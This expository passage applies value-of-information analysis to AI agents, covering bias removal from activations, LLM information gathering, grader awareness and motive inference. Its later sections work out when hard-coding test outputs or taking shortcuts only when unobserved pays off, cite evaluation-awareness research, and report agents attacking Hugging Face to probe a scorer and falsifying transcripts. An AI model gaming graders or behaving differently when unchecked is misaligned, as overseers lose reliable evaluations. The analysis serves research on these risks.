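Some proxies for a deleted attribute are hard to spot. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A study of nine language models, cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that the wording of résumés still reveals identity after anonymization. *Drop the shortcuts* reported that randomly altering training images made race harder to detect and diagnoses fairer.

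Another approach is to remove the attribute from the model's internal activations. Karvonen and Marks describe a method called LEACE that makes the average activation the same for each group. A linear model then can't predict the attribute, but a more flexible one may. Suppose an activation is always 0 for one group and is equally likely to be −1 or 1 for the other. Both averages are 0, so a linear regression can't predict the group, but the activation's absolute value identifies it every time.

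After Kim and colleagues removed the linear signals for sex and race, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. Their simple disease classifier couldn't use the remaining information in the same way, but a more complex one might.

Karvonen and Marks edited activations while the language model was running, without retraining it. They found a direction $u$ for race and another for gender by comparing average activations for different groups in a separate, synthetic dataset. For each direction, they replaced an activation $v$ with

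$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ extends along $u$, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If the averages along the race direction were 3 for one group and 1 for the other, for example, every applicant's activation would get the value 2 along that direction.

After the edit, gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, including in the test with college affiliations. The researchers had not used colleges to find the directions, so the smaller gap in that test is evidence that the models had partly treated college as a sign of race. Nobody retrained the models, so the result concerns what they were already using, unlike the falls in AUC that Kim and colleagues measured.

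The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma-3 models. A cruder edit that set the activations along these directions to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Directions also do not always transfer between prompts. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan, using a different method on smaller models, roughly halved racial bias but found that the edit worked poorly with other prompt templates.

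In adversarial removal, developers train a second network alongside the diagnostic network to predict the attribute from its activations, and they adjust the diagnostic network to make those predictions fail. In Yang and colleagues' study, ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80. Adversarial removal could close this gap with little change in AUC. This result is compatible with that of Kim and colleagues, who failed to narrow gaps, because they edited fixed activations and compared AUCs, while Yang and colleagues retrained whole networks and compared error rates at a threshold.

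When the task was to identify X-rays with no abnormality, networks with more equal error rates across groups had larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies.

The improvements also did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of the 16 task and attribute combinations Yang and colleagues examined, networks with smaller gaps on the Boston data tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. A hospital adopting an outside model would still have to check the model's error rates on its own patients.

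## Agents that can act to obtain information

So far, the analyst has decided what the agent observes. But a language model that can search the web, or run tests on a program it has written, partly controls what it observes. If an unobserved variable has positive value of information, the agent can infer it from proxies, as the calorie system infers activity from steps. If its actions allow, it can also observe the variable directly, like the poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. Everitt and colleagues also give the example of a company that orders an extra market analysis before deciding.

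The opponent's cards have positive value even if the diagram includes no way for the agent to see them. Designers can therefore use the graphical test to list variables that may need protection, in case an agent finds an unforeseen way to observe them.

### Paying to look

To include the option of looking, the analyst adds an earlier decision and a node for what the agent sees, which shows $X$ if the agent looks and is blank otherwise. Suppose looking costs $c$, in the same units as utility, and affects nothing else. Then

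$$V(\text{look}) = V^*(M_{X \to D}) - c,$$
$$V(\text{don't look}) = V^*(M_{X \not\to D}).$$

The difference is $\mathrm{VoI}(X) - c$, so the agent gains from looking only if the information is worth more than it costs. The traveller whose forecast was worth 1 should buy it for 0.4 but not for 1.5.

Subtracting the cost from utility in this way is a common assumption in economics, and *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) uses it too. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) proves the same rule for an agent that can either act now or first obtain one piece of context.

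The cost of obtaining information can include the risk of a penalty. If seeing the cards is worth 10 chips and a peeking player gets caught one time in twenty, a fine of more than 200 chips removes the incentive to peek. If the chance of getting caught falls to one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 1,000 chips.

An agent can often wait to see whether it needs the information. In an example from *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), reading a stored receipt is worth 1/8 in one situation and 3/8 in another. If the two are equally likely and each reading carries a penalty of 1/4, an agent gains nothing on average by always reading the receipt, but gains 1/16 by reading it only in the second situation.

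An agent that judges observations one at a time can miss those that are useful only together. In the contest where a player wins if two coins match, seeing one coin was worth nothing and seeing both was worth 0.5. If each look reduces the payoff by 0.1, an agent that considers only the next look will never look at either coin, although looking at both would bring a net gain of 0.3.

### Value of control

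An agent may also benefit from changing a variable. The value of control of $X$ is how much the best achievable expected utility would rise if the agent could also choose how $X$ behaves:

$$\mathrm{VoC}(X) = \max_{\pi,\, g} V^{\pi, g} - \max_{\pi} V^{\pi},$$

where $g$ is a new rule for $X$ that replaces its usual probabilities. To find out whether a single-decision graph admits a positive value, the analyst deletes the nonrequisite information links and checks for a directed path from $X$ to a utility. The path must follow the arrows because, as Everitt and colleagues explain, information can flow both ways along a causal arrow but influence flows only forward, as with the fuel tank and its gauge.

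The two tests often give the same answer, but in the fitness-tracker example they differ for two of the variables below.

| Variable | Can be worth observing | Can be worth controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes |
| Tracker firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Dirty gym clothes | Yes | No |
| Tracker designer's skill, if the firmware is known | No | Yes |
| Estimated walking distance | No | No |

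Controlling physical activity can improve fitness directly, while controlling the firmware helps only by making the step count more informative. In the earlier example where half the trackers reversed their readings, a system that saw only the step count could do no better than guess. Installing normal firmware on every tracker would raise its score from 0.5 to 1, the same gain as learning which firmware each tracker had.

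Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, but rubbing mud on them would not make anyone fitter and would spoil the evidence. The skill of the tracker's designer, by contrast, could be useful to change but not to observe. A better designer might have made a better tracker, but a system that already knows the firmware learns nothing useful from facts about the designer.

A variable can have positive value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. For example, someone watering a lawn might like to control the weather, but their sprinkler doesn't affect it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a narrower "instrumental control incentive", which requires the variable to lie on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility.

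A question-answering system rewarded for accuracy can have an incentive to influence the outcome it predicts as well as to learn about it. For example, if investors read its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, they may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle avoids this incentive to influence the outcome by rewarding accuracy only when nobody reads the answer.

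### How well language models gather information

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models three to five blocks and asked them to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure any block repeatedly, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 8 cm and 9 cm tall, measuring each once gives about a 20% chance of getting their order wrong. Averaging four measurements of each cuts that chance to about 5%.

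The researchers also gave each model the separate task of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers the model would have built if it had estimated every block that well, and calculated

$$\frac{\text{actual height} - \text{height with random choices}}{\text{simulated height} - \text{height with random choices}},$$

using average heights. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, simulated ones 17.5 cm and actual ones 16.5 cm, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that the model used all the measuring ability it had shown, even if a perfect measurer would have done better.

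Most models scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once in one run, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Adding "really go for it" to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions helped, but it still fell short of its full abilities.

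Measurements carried no penalty in this task, so stopping early was a mistake by the task's standard. But Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to finish promptly and answer briefly. If so, training implicitly penalized each measurement, and stopping early may have been closer to what it rewarded. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the study excluded reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses.

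In a later experiment, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (*Calibrate-Then-Act*, 2026) told a model how much each check for information would reduce its reward. One of three boxes held a prize. The model could guess immediately or check boxes first, but each check multiplied its final reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The reference policy was to guess once a box's probability of holding the prize exceeded $\gamma$, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

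| | Games matching the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, not told the boxes' probabilities | 23% | 0.476 |
| Qwen3-8B, told the probabilities | 94% | 0.625 |
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |

Once it had the numbers, the model could therefore account for the reward lost by looking. The reference policy is not always optimal with three boxes. If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, guessing immediately earns 0.5 on average, while checking first earns at most 0.48.

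Agents are seldom given probabilities in real tasks. In another of the experiments, the model had to write code to read a data file and could first test its guesses about the file's format. Reinforcement learning raised the reward, but the trained model always ran a test before trying any code, even when trying the code carried a smaller penalty. Training the model with estimates of the likely format made its choices vary with the penalties and raised its average reward from 0.259 to 0.268.

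Models can get better at tasks with hidden information through practice. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a model on simulated tasks such as managing stock without seeing the demand for each product. Its average score on five kinds of task rose from 0.204 to 0.815, where 0 matches a fixed default policy and 1 is the best possible result with full information. The score also depends on how well the model acts on what it finds, so better information-gathering may account for only part of the improvement.

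In other experiments, models committed too early or explored in unhelpful ways. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two peers. They usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and often stuck with the worse one, while a standard exploration algorithm mostly found the better one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces and acted on it, but that stating a stronger intention to explore was not associated with gaining more information.

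These results show that models often gather information when it helps, but they don't show that models gather the right amount. A poor result may also reflect a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can consistently fail at a goal it is pursuing.

### Knowledge of graders and tests

Information about how the grader works can be valuable to a model in training. Suppose a model can either try to solve a programming problem properly, which succeeds 60% of the time, or hard-code the expected test outputs. One grader checks only the outputs and always accepts hard-coded answers. Another also reads the code and always rejects them. If the graders are equally likely and the model can't tell which it faces, it does best by trying a proper solution, with an expected score of 0.6. If it knows the grader,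 it can hard-code for the first and try a proper solution for the second, which raises its expected score to 0.8. Knowing the grader is therefore worth 0.2. It would be worth nothing if both graders rejected hard-coded answers.

Knowing whether anyone is checking can be valuable to an agent for the same reason. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point when nobody checks and loses 5 when somebody does, and checks happen 20% of the time. Always taking the shortcut loses 0.2 points on average, so an agent that can't tell when it is being checked should avoid it. An agent that can tell will take the shortcut only when nobody is checking, and gain 0.8 points on average. But if every training episode is checked in the same way, the agent can't raise its training reward by finding out whether it is being checked.

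Some evidence suggests that models reason about graders and tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, without special prompting.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that Olmo3, a family of open models, thought it was being tested at successive stages of its training. They used prompts from an honesty benchmark, and a separate language model judged whether each response suggested such awareness. For the larger version, the share of responses with any sign of it rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. For the smaller version, the share rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after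 supervised fine-tuning and was 3.2% at the end.

Nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. In the larger version, the share of responses with clearer signs fell from 0.53% to 0.13%. The final model also wrote out its reasoning, which gave it more chances to mention a test. These figures therefore don't show that training rewarded the model for recognizing tests.

A model can encode information without using it, as X-ray models can with race. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the activations of all six models they studied, but this signal barely predicted which responses would mention a test. Pushing the activations towards the "test" side made some models mention tests more often, but this doesn't show that models behave better when they classify a prompt as a test.

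This matters to evaluators even when they can't measure the effect on behaviour. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results might be unreliable.

### Inferring motive from information-seeking

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

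METR had access to many of the agents' messages and written reasoning, which are better evidence of motive than actions alone. But the records were incomplete, and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and describe those agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Written reasoning can also omit factors that influenced a decision. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring decisions depended on applicants' apparent race or gender, but its explanations never mentioned either.

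Even with a complete record of what an agent tried to find out, an observer could not be sure why, because the same information can be valuable for many different goals. For example, one student may ask for a marking scheme to get the highest possible mark, and another to learn what the teacher thinks is important. Both benefit from reading it, so the observer could not infer either student's goal from the request. The observer would learn more if the scheme had an obvious error that gave marks for a wrong answer, because only the first student would have a reason to write that answer.
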